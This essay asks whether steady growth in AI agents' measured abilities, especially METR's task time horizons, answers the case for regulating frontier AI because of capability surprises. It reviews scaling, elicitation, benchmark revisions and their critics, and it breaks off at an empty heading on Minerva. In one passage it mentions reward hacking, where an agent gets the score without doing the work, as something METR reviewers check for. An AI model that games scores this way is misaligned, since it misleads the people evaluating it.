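# Can Steady Trends in AI Agents' Abilities Answer the Argument from Capability Surprise?

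## The surprise argument for regulating AI and the reply from steady trends

A capability surprise occurs when an AI model turns out to have an important ability that its developers or regulators did not expect it to have at that time. Since 2023, the possibility of such surprises has been one of the main arguments for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The surprise argument is that if a model might turn out to be able to help design a pathogen or break into a power grid, and nobody can tell beforehand, governments have a reason to require tests and precautions before its release. Skeptics reply with the trend argument, which is that researchers have measured the abilities of AI systems for years and the measurements lie close to steady curves, so the curves give regulators enough warning.

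Most of the disagreement now concerns what happens to a model after the first stage of its training.

### One model, before and after

A theatre might ask a language model to fix its booking program, which crashes whenever a customer picks 29 February.

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns from a vast stock of documents to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Engineers track its progress by the loss, which measures how badly it predicts. If the pretrained model is given the theatre's complaint, it may well continue with a second complaint, because one complaint often follows another on web forums. The model has learned a great deal about leap years and code, but the theatre gets little benefit from that knowledge.

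Post-training is all the training that comes later. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. The model now answers the complaint by suggesting a repair, but it still cannot open the theatre's program or check that the repair works.

To do that, the model needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives it the files, runs the commands it writes and returns the results to it in a loop. The scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. But the model and scaffold together, which engineers call an agent, can run the booking program, find that the first repair broke the refund page, and try again.

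Developers can also turn the same model into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, by giving it a longer course of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Given the theatre's fault, a reasoning model may write out several possible causes and rule out most of them before editing the code.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning or more computation. Much of the surprise argument now depends on the gap between what a model does in a test and what it can do with better elicitation. A tester who had only chatted with the theatre's model would have reported that it could suggest repairs but not carry them out. That would have been accurate about the test but wrong about what the same model could do a week later in someone else's scaffold.

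### The argument from surprise

The standard statement of the surprise argument comes from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023). *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with two dozen contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, calls it the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". Models' overall performance, measured by loss, has improved smoothly with more computation, parameters and data. But specific abilities, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved quite suddenly. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything it might be able to do. After a model's release, people also keep finding ways to get more out of it, by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or asking it to reason step by step.

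From this they conclude that rules for particular settings, such as policing, would miss dangers that come with the model itself. They want developers to assess risks before release and again when important new information about a model's abilities emerges. They also want outside experts to examine models and regulators to know what companies are building, and they consider licensing. Surprise alone would hardly justify all these measures, but they argue that surprise matters because models spread. Companies publish model weights, thieves may steal them, and rivals reproduce the results. A developer might therefore not learn that a model should have stayed private until copies are widespread.

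In 2023 the better-known part of the evidence was the sudden jumps in ability as developers trained larger models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) had already paired smooth general progress with abrupt gains on specific tasks, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) still described specific capabilities as hard to predict. But critics had found substantial problems with the evidence for the jumps, including scoring methods that can make gradual improvement look sudden. If a correct answer is ten tokens long and the grader accepts only a perfect match, a model that gets each token right half the time passes about one question in a thousand (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). At 80 percent accuracy per token it passes 11 percent of questions, and at 99 percent it passes 90 percent. Moderate gains in accuracy per token can therefore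 produce a large jump in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved exact-match or multiple-choice scoring, which can produce this effect.

Sparse data also made gains look more sudden. With only five models spread over many orders of magnitude of computation, a steep but smooth curve can't be told apart from a jump. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) used many more models and could often forecast where an ability would start to improve rapidly, using only models that scored slightly above chance.

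Safety researchers at Google DeepMind reviewed these disputes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90 percent on a task in one step, and the two they describe each involved at least roughly ten times more training computation. They also saw two weaknesses in the critics' argument. Somebody may have picked a gentler score after seeing the jump it removes, and in practice people usually care whether the whole answer works.

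They also pointed out that studies of sudden jumps mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Academics tend to hold the scaffold fixed and vary only the model's scale, which isolates the effect of scale. But post-training can add ability at a small fraction of the original training cost. The DeepMind researchers worried that someone outside the company could discover a technique that needs only ordinary customer access and greatly improves models already on the market. Users would then have abilities that no safety test had covered.

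The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 pushed the debate further in this direction, because post-training now accounted for much more of the progress. It also exposed a practical difficulty with a proposal by Anderljung and colleagues to identify frontier models at first by the computation used to train them, with 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold. Such a rule covers large training runs but does much less about a model that later gains a dangerous skill with little extra computation.

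### The argument from trends

A skeptic can accept that all these gains are real. The trend argument, laid out in full, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers can measure the gains made after pretraining, because they test finished systems, scaffold included.
2. The measurements fall on a steady curve.
3. The curve outlasts changes of method. When one source of progress slows, another takes its place.
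4. The curve tracks the dangerous abilities, or at least rises in step with them.
5. Regulators can therefore see danger coming, and have no need to restrict models in advance.

This argument is a reconstruction, and its parts come from different people. The best-known curve comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The longest time horizon has doubled at a fairly regular pace since 2019. For the third premise, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that new algorithms are largely discoveries made in the course of scaling, and that over several years AI keeps getting more intelligent as computers get larger. Outright defenders of the fourth premise are the hardest to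 find. In *Straight lines on graphs*, the blogger joelbkr suggests that abilities in different fields improve at similar rates despite being at very different levels, but adds that this is a helpful starting place and not literally true.

The most careful version of the smooth-progress view is the DeepMind researchers' assumption of "approximate continuity". They assume that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They make no such assumption about progress per year. They allow for occasional sudden gains if the model does not go from incapable to reliable in a single jump, if surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable resources, and if each stays within a narrow skill. They support the assumption partly with history, since large jumps have been rare in technologies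 that many people were already working hard to improve, and partly with results on broad benchmarks. One study they cite could extrapolate scores across a tenfold increase in computation with errors of up to 20 percentage points, which is a wide margin for judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Another predicted average performance over 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computation.

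They draw only a limited conclusion from continuity. A developer may prepare for the abilities that current trends make foreseeable, and build the tests and controls ahead of time, without trying to guard against every ability imaginable. For severe harms, they reject waiting to see what goes wrong. OpenAI draws a more permissive conclusion in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It reasons that if progress is continuous, releasing models step by step lets everyone learn from each one, so deployment helps safety.

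Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, comes closest to the fifth step. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), his essay with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects "fast takeoff" scenarios and argues that keeping control of AI does not require drastic policy interventions. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, he explains why he expects progress to be continuous by default and says good research can help make it so. Without that assumption, he worries, the case for burdensome policies starts to resemble a case for preparing today because aliens could land tomorrow. He thinks restricting openly released models now because of future risks would require far more evidence than exists and would damage governments' legitimacy. His objection to burdensome restrictions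 in advance leaves room for plenty of other regulation, and he strongly supports making companies disclose more about how they use AI internally.

A related but blunter argument has circulated in politics. David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). His post, which the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), cites leading models that cluster around similar scores and companies that keep overtaking one another. Those are good reasons to doubt that one company will leave the rest behind, but they have little bearing on surprise, since five companies could unexpectedly produce models with the same dangerous ability in the same month.

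### Smooth curves and unknown dates

Defenders of the surprise argument dispute the third premise by pointing to changes of method that outsiders cannot foresee. According to Pachocki, the first results that convinced OpenAI it could scale the training of reasoning models came in mid-2023. The company released its first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so for over a year anyone extrapolating from public models was unaware of those results. Pachocki also describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments and adds that "we are sometimes surprised by their results". The DeepMind researchers allow that a radically different training technique could follow its own scaling law and start well above the existing baseline, though they consider this unlikely. Such a technique would produce a trend break, a lasting change in the slope or level of the curve.

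The possibility of unforeseen methods is a reason for precaution, but it also makes precautionary rules hard to design. In *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht says he is unsure whether rules should apply to models, systems or companies, and whether they should come before or after harm, because he does not know which technical paradigm will prevail.

The other reply would hold even if the trend stayed perfectly steady. A hazard threshold is the level of ability at which a model would add seriously to the risk of large-scale harm, and its position is usually a guess. If the best time horizon is now *h*, the threshold lies at *H*, and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait is *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months. If *d* is six and experts can place *H* only within a factor of sixteen, which is four doublings, the date when models reach the threshold is uncertain by two years, even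 with the trend known exactly. If the doubling time were three months, the uncertainty would shrink to one year, but the wait would also halve.

Cotra asked Narayanan to consider a harder case, in which the first proper trial finds that AI can already talk random high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan answered that testing should show how close models are getting well before that point, and that he would rather tighten controls on the materials for synthesis than pause AI. He could accept some form of pause if the trial were compelling enough and pausing would really keep the ability from attackers. They disagree mainly about whether anyone will have run the earlier tests.

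Both sides often conflate three claims: that progress is smooth, that it is predictable, and that the arrival of danger is predictable. Whether progress looks smooth depends on what is on the horizontal axis. Suppose a model's score rises five points each time the inputs to research double. If they double once a year, the score gains five points a year. If AI systems take over the research and the inputs double every month, the score gains sixty points a year, but the plot of score against inputs keeps the same shape. The DeepMind researchers accept that automated AI research could bring a large jump in calendar time even while approximate continuity held. When OpenAI announced that it had come to see progress as continuous, MIRI, in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), asked what "continuous" was supposed to mean. The answer is particularly important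 to regulators because they work in calendar time.

Predictability also requires that someone can say beforehand where the curve will be on a given date. The DeepMind researchers report fairly regular gains with computation on benchmarks including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. Yet Anderljung and colleagues note that successive models, including GPT-4, scored well above what forecasters had predicted for MMLU.

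Predicting when AI will become dangerous requires a reliable curve, a known threshold, and some assurance that the curve measures the relevant ability. Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. A curve built from checkable tasks will therefore predict the danger too early if the harm depends on messy, open-ended work, while the warning may come too late if the harm depends on a narrow skill that nobody has tracked.

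Many of the people who publish or rely on these trends do not share the skeptics' conclusion about policy. METR measures time horizons partly to learn when models might become dangerous, and it has helped develop company policies that tie safeguards to measured abilities. It does not argue that a steady trend makes regulation unnecessary. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend time horizons as one indicator among several, and want monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate. Pachocki, who firmly believes in steady returns to computation, wants widely mandated safety bars that developers must meet before they continue.

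## METR's measure of task length and its growth since 2019

The trend argument relies most on the time-horizon measurements that METR has published since March 2025. METR reduces about a thousand test runs to one number per model, and several of its choices in doing so affect how steep and how steady the resulting curve looks.

### From human hours to a time horizon

Benchmark scores are hard to interpret. Someone who learns that a model got 70 percent on a programming test knows little about what it could do at work, but most people have some idea of what a skilled programmer gets done in an hour. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, therefore proposed expressing AI agents' ability in human working time. Length was also worth measuring because agents often seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill that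 a single step requires, according to the summary METR published alongside the paper under the same title (2025).

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. Some require little more than looking up a fact, while the longest would take a professional about 30 hours.

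METR then pays people to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. These contractors average about five years of relevant experience. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, put the typical number of attempts at about four per task in their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours, the task's human time is two hours. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29 percent of tasks that have no valid timings, for instance because too few people succeeded.

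To test an agent, METR puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and has the agent attempt each task in the main suite six times. Reviewers check suspicious successes for reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the work, for example by exploiting a bug in the scoring program. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each agent. If *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

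ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely and positive when success is more likely. On the right, α represents the agent's ability, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR chooses the α and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures, giving a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. The plot of *p* against the logarithm of human time is a backward S that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

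The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. There the left side is zero, so log₂(*h*₅₀) = α/β. At 80 percent the odds are four to one, and ln 4 is about 1.386, which gives

*h*₈₀ = *h*₅₀ ÷ 2^(1.386/β)

In January 2026 METR estimated the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released two months earlier, at 320 minutes. If its β were 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, its 80 percent horizon would be 2.31 doublings shorter (1.386 ÷ 0.6), or about 65 minutes. It would have a 95 percent chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 28 percent chance of completing a sixteen-hour one. With a β of 1, the 50 percent horizon would still be 320 minutes, but the 80 percent horizon would be about two hours. Two agents with the same 50 percent horizon can therefore differ considerably in how reliably they complete shorter tasks.

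When an agent attempts tasks at its 50 percent horizon, its results vary mostly from task to task rather than between attempts at the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group keeps its current estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. They looked at sets of repeated attempts by one AI at one task and found that 83 percent were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the attempts were independent.

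The horizon is an average over many kinds of work, which matters for the surprise argument. An agent with a two-hour horizon already completes some three-hour tasks every time, but a regulator cannot tell from the horizon alone whether a particular dangerous task is one of them.

### Seven months, four months or three

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 170 tasks and to models released between 2019 and early 2025. They plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date, using a vertical scale where each doubling takes up the same height, and the points fell close to a straight line. The horizon doubled about every seven months.

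The steady growth is a finding about the models, not a product of the method, since release dates play no part in calculating the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Kwa and colleagues also found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Under linear growth, the horizon would gain the same number of minutes every year. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling would take less time than the last, and the horizon would become infinite on some finite date.

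METR has not adopted a logistic trend, in which growth eventually levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. It explains that the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a sensible reason not to publish an estimate, but it also means that the data cannot rule out a ceiling.

In January 2026 METR changed its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15, and revising the description, the human time or both for another 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the resulting suite of 228 tasks. Many of the tasks METR revised or removed had been confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched the software it uses to run the tests, which had only a small effect on the results. It then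 remeasured 14 of the 33 models that had an earlier estimate and recalculated the doubling times.

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, which METR obtains by repeating the calculation on random redraws of its tasks and runs.

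The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two calculations share their three earliest points. METR didn't remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, since doing so would have required substantial changes to the scaffold. In the rows where every point comes from the new suite, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter than before.

The slope steepened because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the original version from March 2023 fell by 35 percent, from 5.4 to 3.5. GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11 percent, from 289 to 320. The original GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 were released about 32 months apart. Re-estimating these two unchanged models raised the number of doublings between them from 5.7 to 6.5, which shortened the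 doubling time from 5.6 months to five.

METR explains that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It thinks the new suite is better and accepts the change in what the suite measures. It also warns against taking too much comfort from the overlap between the old and new confidence intervals, because those intervals describe how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks. Changing only some of the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth.

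Estimates over short periods also varied before the revision. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written in August, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. METR later fitted a trend to the models released since 2024, using the original suite, and got 109 days. The two estimates cover different periods and may use different methods, but a handful of new models can evidently change the result by weeks. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's first hint of an acceleration in 2024 rested on only six data points.

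A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every three and a half months grows nearly elevenfold. There is fairly good evidence that growth sped up after 2023, because both task suites show a shorter doubling time in the later periods. The size of the speedup depends on the tasks and the starting month used to measure it.

### When the tasks ran out

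To find where an agent's curve crosses 50 percent, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. As agents became able to complete tasks of nearly that length, METR had fewer failures from which to estimate the upper part of the curve. The test is then saturated, meaning that the best models pass so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them.

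The 31 long tasks in the January suite narrowed the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon. The upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate with the old suite to 2.3 times with the new one. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks. The human times for the other 26 were estimates, which made the top of the scale less reliable.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, appeared in February 2026 and nearly saturated METR's task suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who had by then joined METR, gave the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Cotra did not take the central estimate literally and put more weight on a count of successes. The suite had 19 software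 engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The mistake had affected its published measurements. Regularization hardly matters for an agent in the middle of the scale, but it can shift the horizon of an agent that passes almost every task. Such an agent fails too few tasks to show clearly how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a much longer task length.

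On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, to its chart. METR estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The same day, it added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. The result is best read as a lower bound, consistent with both the older trend and a considerably faster one.

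METR then added no new measurements to the chart between May and November. In September its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity and says that nobody should treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. The gap is still awkward for the trend argument, whose first premise is that researchers can measure the gains made after pretraining. Anyone using this curve as an early warning would have had no new reading in those months, and the last reading before them was for a model whose horizon the tests could no longer determine.

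In an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results from a new task suite, TH2. They add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". TH2 has more open-ended work than the old suite, and tasks estimated to take people far longer. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the doubling times METR had calculated in January: 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

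Press accounts of the update made the trend look more constant than it has been. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, says the doubling time on the original plot was four months, but the original paper reported seven. Four months is roughly the January 2026 estimate for models released since 2023. Comparing 3.6 months with four suggests that little has changed, while comparing it with seven suggests that progress is now nearly twice as fast as it was from 2019 to early 2025. Newsroom America also reports that the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment.

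### How far to trust the minutes

The curve-fitting formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on results from 26 AIs and all 228 tasks. They fitted a single flexible curve for all the AIs, letting the data determine how difficulty depends on human time. Over most of the range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, as the formula assumes. But between 2 and 30 minutes the curve was nearly flat, so a task that takes a person 20 minutes was hardly harder for the AIs than one that takes three.

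Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart. To check whether their curve was an improvement, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the task families and used it to predict results on the remaining fifth. The curve predicted better than a version of METR's straight-line method on all 12 measures they had chosen. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the new curve moved some of those horizons outside METR's 95 percent intervals.

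Both versions of GPT-4 fall in that band. METR lowered its estimate for one of them from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, a change that looks drastic on the chart but may correspond to a very small difference in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that the acceleration since 2024 is not explained by models passing quickly through the flat stretch, where progress was easy. Their method also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. When they rescaled these scores and plotted them beside METR's horizons, the two were almost identical, and the match was closer than between METR's horizons and the corrected horizons. METR's straight line ignores the flat stretch, and so seems to have tracked ability across the whole suite. If that is right, ability has accelerated too, and the label "minutes" is the doubtful part. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not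 challenge the exponential growth.

Their warning about the future is more serious for anyone who wants to extend the line. In the existing tasks, the relation between human time and difficulty happens to be roughly straight up to about 30 hours. Nobody has a reason in advance to expect the same of tasks that take a week or a month, which might form another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. Human time is also a poor predictor of AI success in some other kinds of work. METR found little correlation between the two when it tried the method on questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study that found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

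METR's calculation treats the human times as exact, though they are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in late November with that uncertainty included. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's contractors as a group were faster or slower than typical experts by about as much as individual contractors differ from one another, the horizons would be all too long or all too short by a factor of 2.3.

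METR also drops failed human attempts from its averages, even though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes them longer than that. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent. Another bias may inflate the horizons. METR says its human times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, because its contractors lack the background that a regular employee would have.

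These errors don't change the doubling time, because a constant factor cancels out. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, then every model's horizon doubles, from GPT-4's to the newest model's, and the line shifts upward without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel. ErnestScribbler could not test one error of this kind: METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose METR's times are right for 5-minute tasks, but the tasks it lists at 16 hours really take 32. Horizons would then have doubled 8.6 times between those two points instead of 7.6, so the doubling time would be about 12 percent shorter than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

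### METR's answers to its critics

Much of the criticism is about how people interpret the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share it as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading. It says an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in eight hours without knowing the project than to a day of an employee's work. The tasks are also cleaner than real jobs, which involve other people and goals that a program can't score, and METR's own research found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

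In response to the concern that its task suite is narrow, METR says it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The similar trends give the trend argument some support, since such growth is apparently not limited to software. But a regulator worried about biology can't tell from the software horizon when AI agents will reach a given horizon in biology. If two fields have the same doubling time but their horizons differ by a factor of 100, they are 6.6 doublings apart, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling.

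Critics also ask why METR reports the task length at which agents fail half the time, since few people would hire a worker who failed that often. METR replies that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on, and one broken task could distort the result. Because the 50 and 80 percent trends have been very similar, METR expects the trends at higher success rates to be similar too. Some readers doubt that the 50 and 80 percent horizons still move together. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* thought the 80 percent horizon had stalled after GPT-4, risen quickly while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and then returned to its earlier slope. That is one person's reading of a chart, but the formula allows the two horizons to grow at different rates, since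 each model has its own β. For the surprise argument, the 50 percent figure or even a lower one may be more relevant, because an attacker who can try many times and keep the one success doesn't need a reliable agent.

Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that saying AI is improving exponentially requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of capability, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature, and that no such scale exists. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is an example of what can go wrong. The objection rules out the loose claim that AI is getting exponentially more capable. METR's data support a narrower claim that the objection doesn't affect, which is that the tasks agents can complete, measured by how long they take humans, have been doubling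 in length at a fairly regular pace.

Even the narrower claim may become hard to test. METR wants each task to be one coherent piece of work. It says a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Cotra doubts that many very long tasks meet this condition. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a month-long software project divides quite well, and a project that takes years of labor almost always consists of smaller ones. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She expects this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a large project is itself difficult. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar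 time a large team would need.

### What holds over years and what holds over months

Some of these errors matter much less over several years than over one. The original GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and by November 2026 the best models had a horizon of about a working week, say 40 hours. That is 9.4 doublings in at most 44 months, or one about every 4.7 months. The two figures come from different suites, but if one of them is wrong by the factor of 2.3, the doubling time is still between 4.1 and 5.4 months. Over so many doublings, even a large error at one end would not change the conclusion that growth has been fast and roughly exponential.

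With the same error over a single year, a horizon that appears to double every 3.6 months could have a true doubling time of anywhere from 2.7 to 5.6 months. That range is wide enough to include both a real slowdown and a real acceleration, so a year of data, or a few new models, is weak evidence for a trend break in either direction.

The trend argument's second premise, that the measurements fall on a steady curve, is therefore sound over long periods, but regulators mostly need short-term forecasts. If a hazard threshold lies at ten times the present horizon, models will reach it after 3.3 doublings, which takes about nine months at the fast end of that range and nineteen at the slow end. This calculation also assumes that regulators know the present horizon, which is hard to measure precisely. When METR measured Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the confidence interval ran from about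 one working day to nearly seven working days.

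## Gains from scaffolds and other additions to finished models

Each point on METR's chart shows how a model performed in one scaffold with a fixed token limit. After METR measures a model, people find better prompts, write better scaffolds, let the model run for longer and sometimes fine-tune it. If these additions brought steady and limited gains, a regulator could allow for them with a fixed safety margin. A modest margin now looks adequate for software tasks but not for cybersecurity. In mathematics, an early combination of additions produced a far larger gain than professional forecasters had expected.

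### A common unit for different additions

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts such gains into training computation. Suppose a developer trains a model with computation *C*, and an addition then raises its score. If a similar model without the addition would need computation *C′* to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain of the addition is *C′*/*C*.

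One of their examples is Toolformer, a language model with about 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. Pretraining took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, and the fine-tuning took roughly a thousandth as many. With its tools, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, although GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, or about 20 times as many as Toolformer's pretraining. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. On translation, Toolformer did not improve significantly despite having a translator, so the gain there was 1.

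Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other additions:

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one group of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
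| Toolformer's tools | From 1 to more than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A scaffold that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

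Most of the additions they scored had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as pretraining. They cite an estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000, and the cheapest fine-tuning they found, at about 0.001 percent, would cost about $500. Few organizations could afford to train such a model, but many more could afford to improve one if they had access to its weights or to a fine-tuning service.

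Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took most of their numbers from the papers that introduced each technique, and inventors tend to report the tests on which their technique helps. The team has little confidence in any single estimate but thinks the estimates are informative as a group. Gains that range from nothing to several thousand are also hard to turn into a safety margin.

The estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Many of the models behind them had received little post-training, whereas developers today teach their models to follow instructions, reason step by step and use tools before release, so adding these techniques again would not produce the same gains. Davidson and colleagues had already found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting when they repeated the calculation with newer models. They left open how much several additions would improve a model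 when combined. Eli and Joel warned that their 2024 forecast, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, contained "a lot of (not always well-justified) guess-work".

### Minerva and the MATH benchmark

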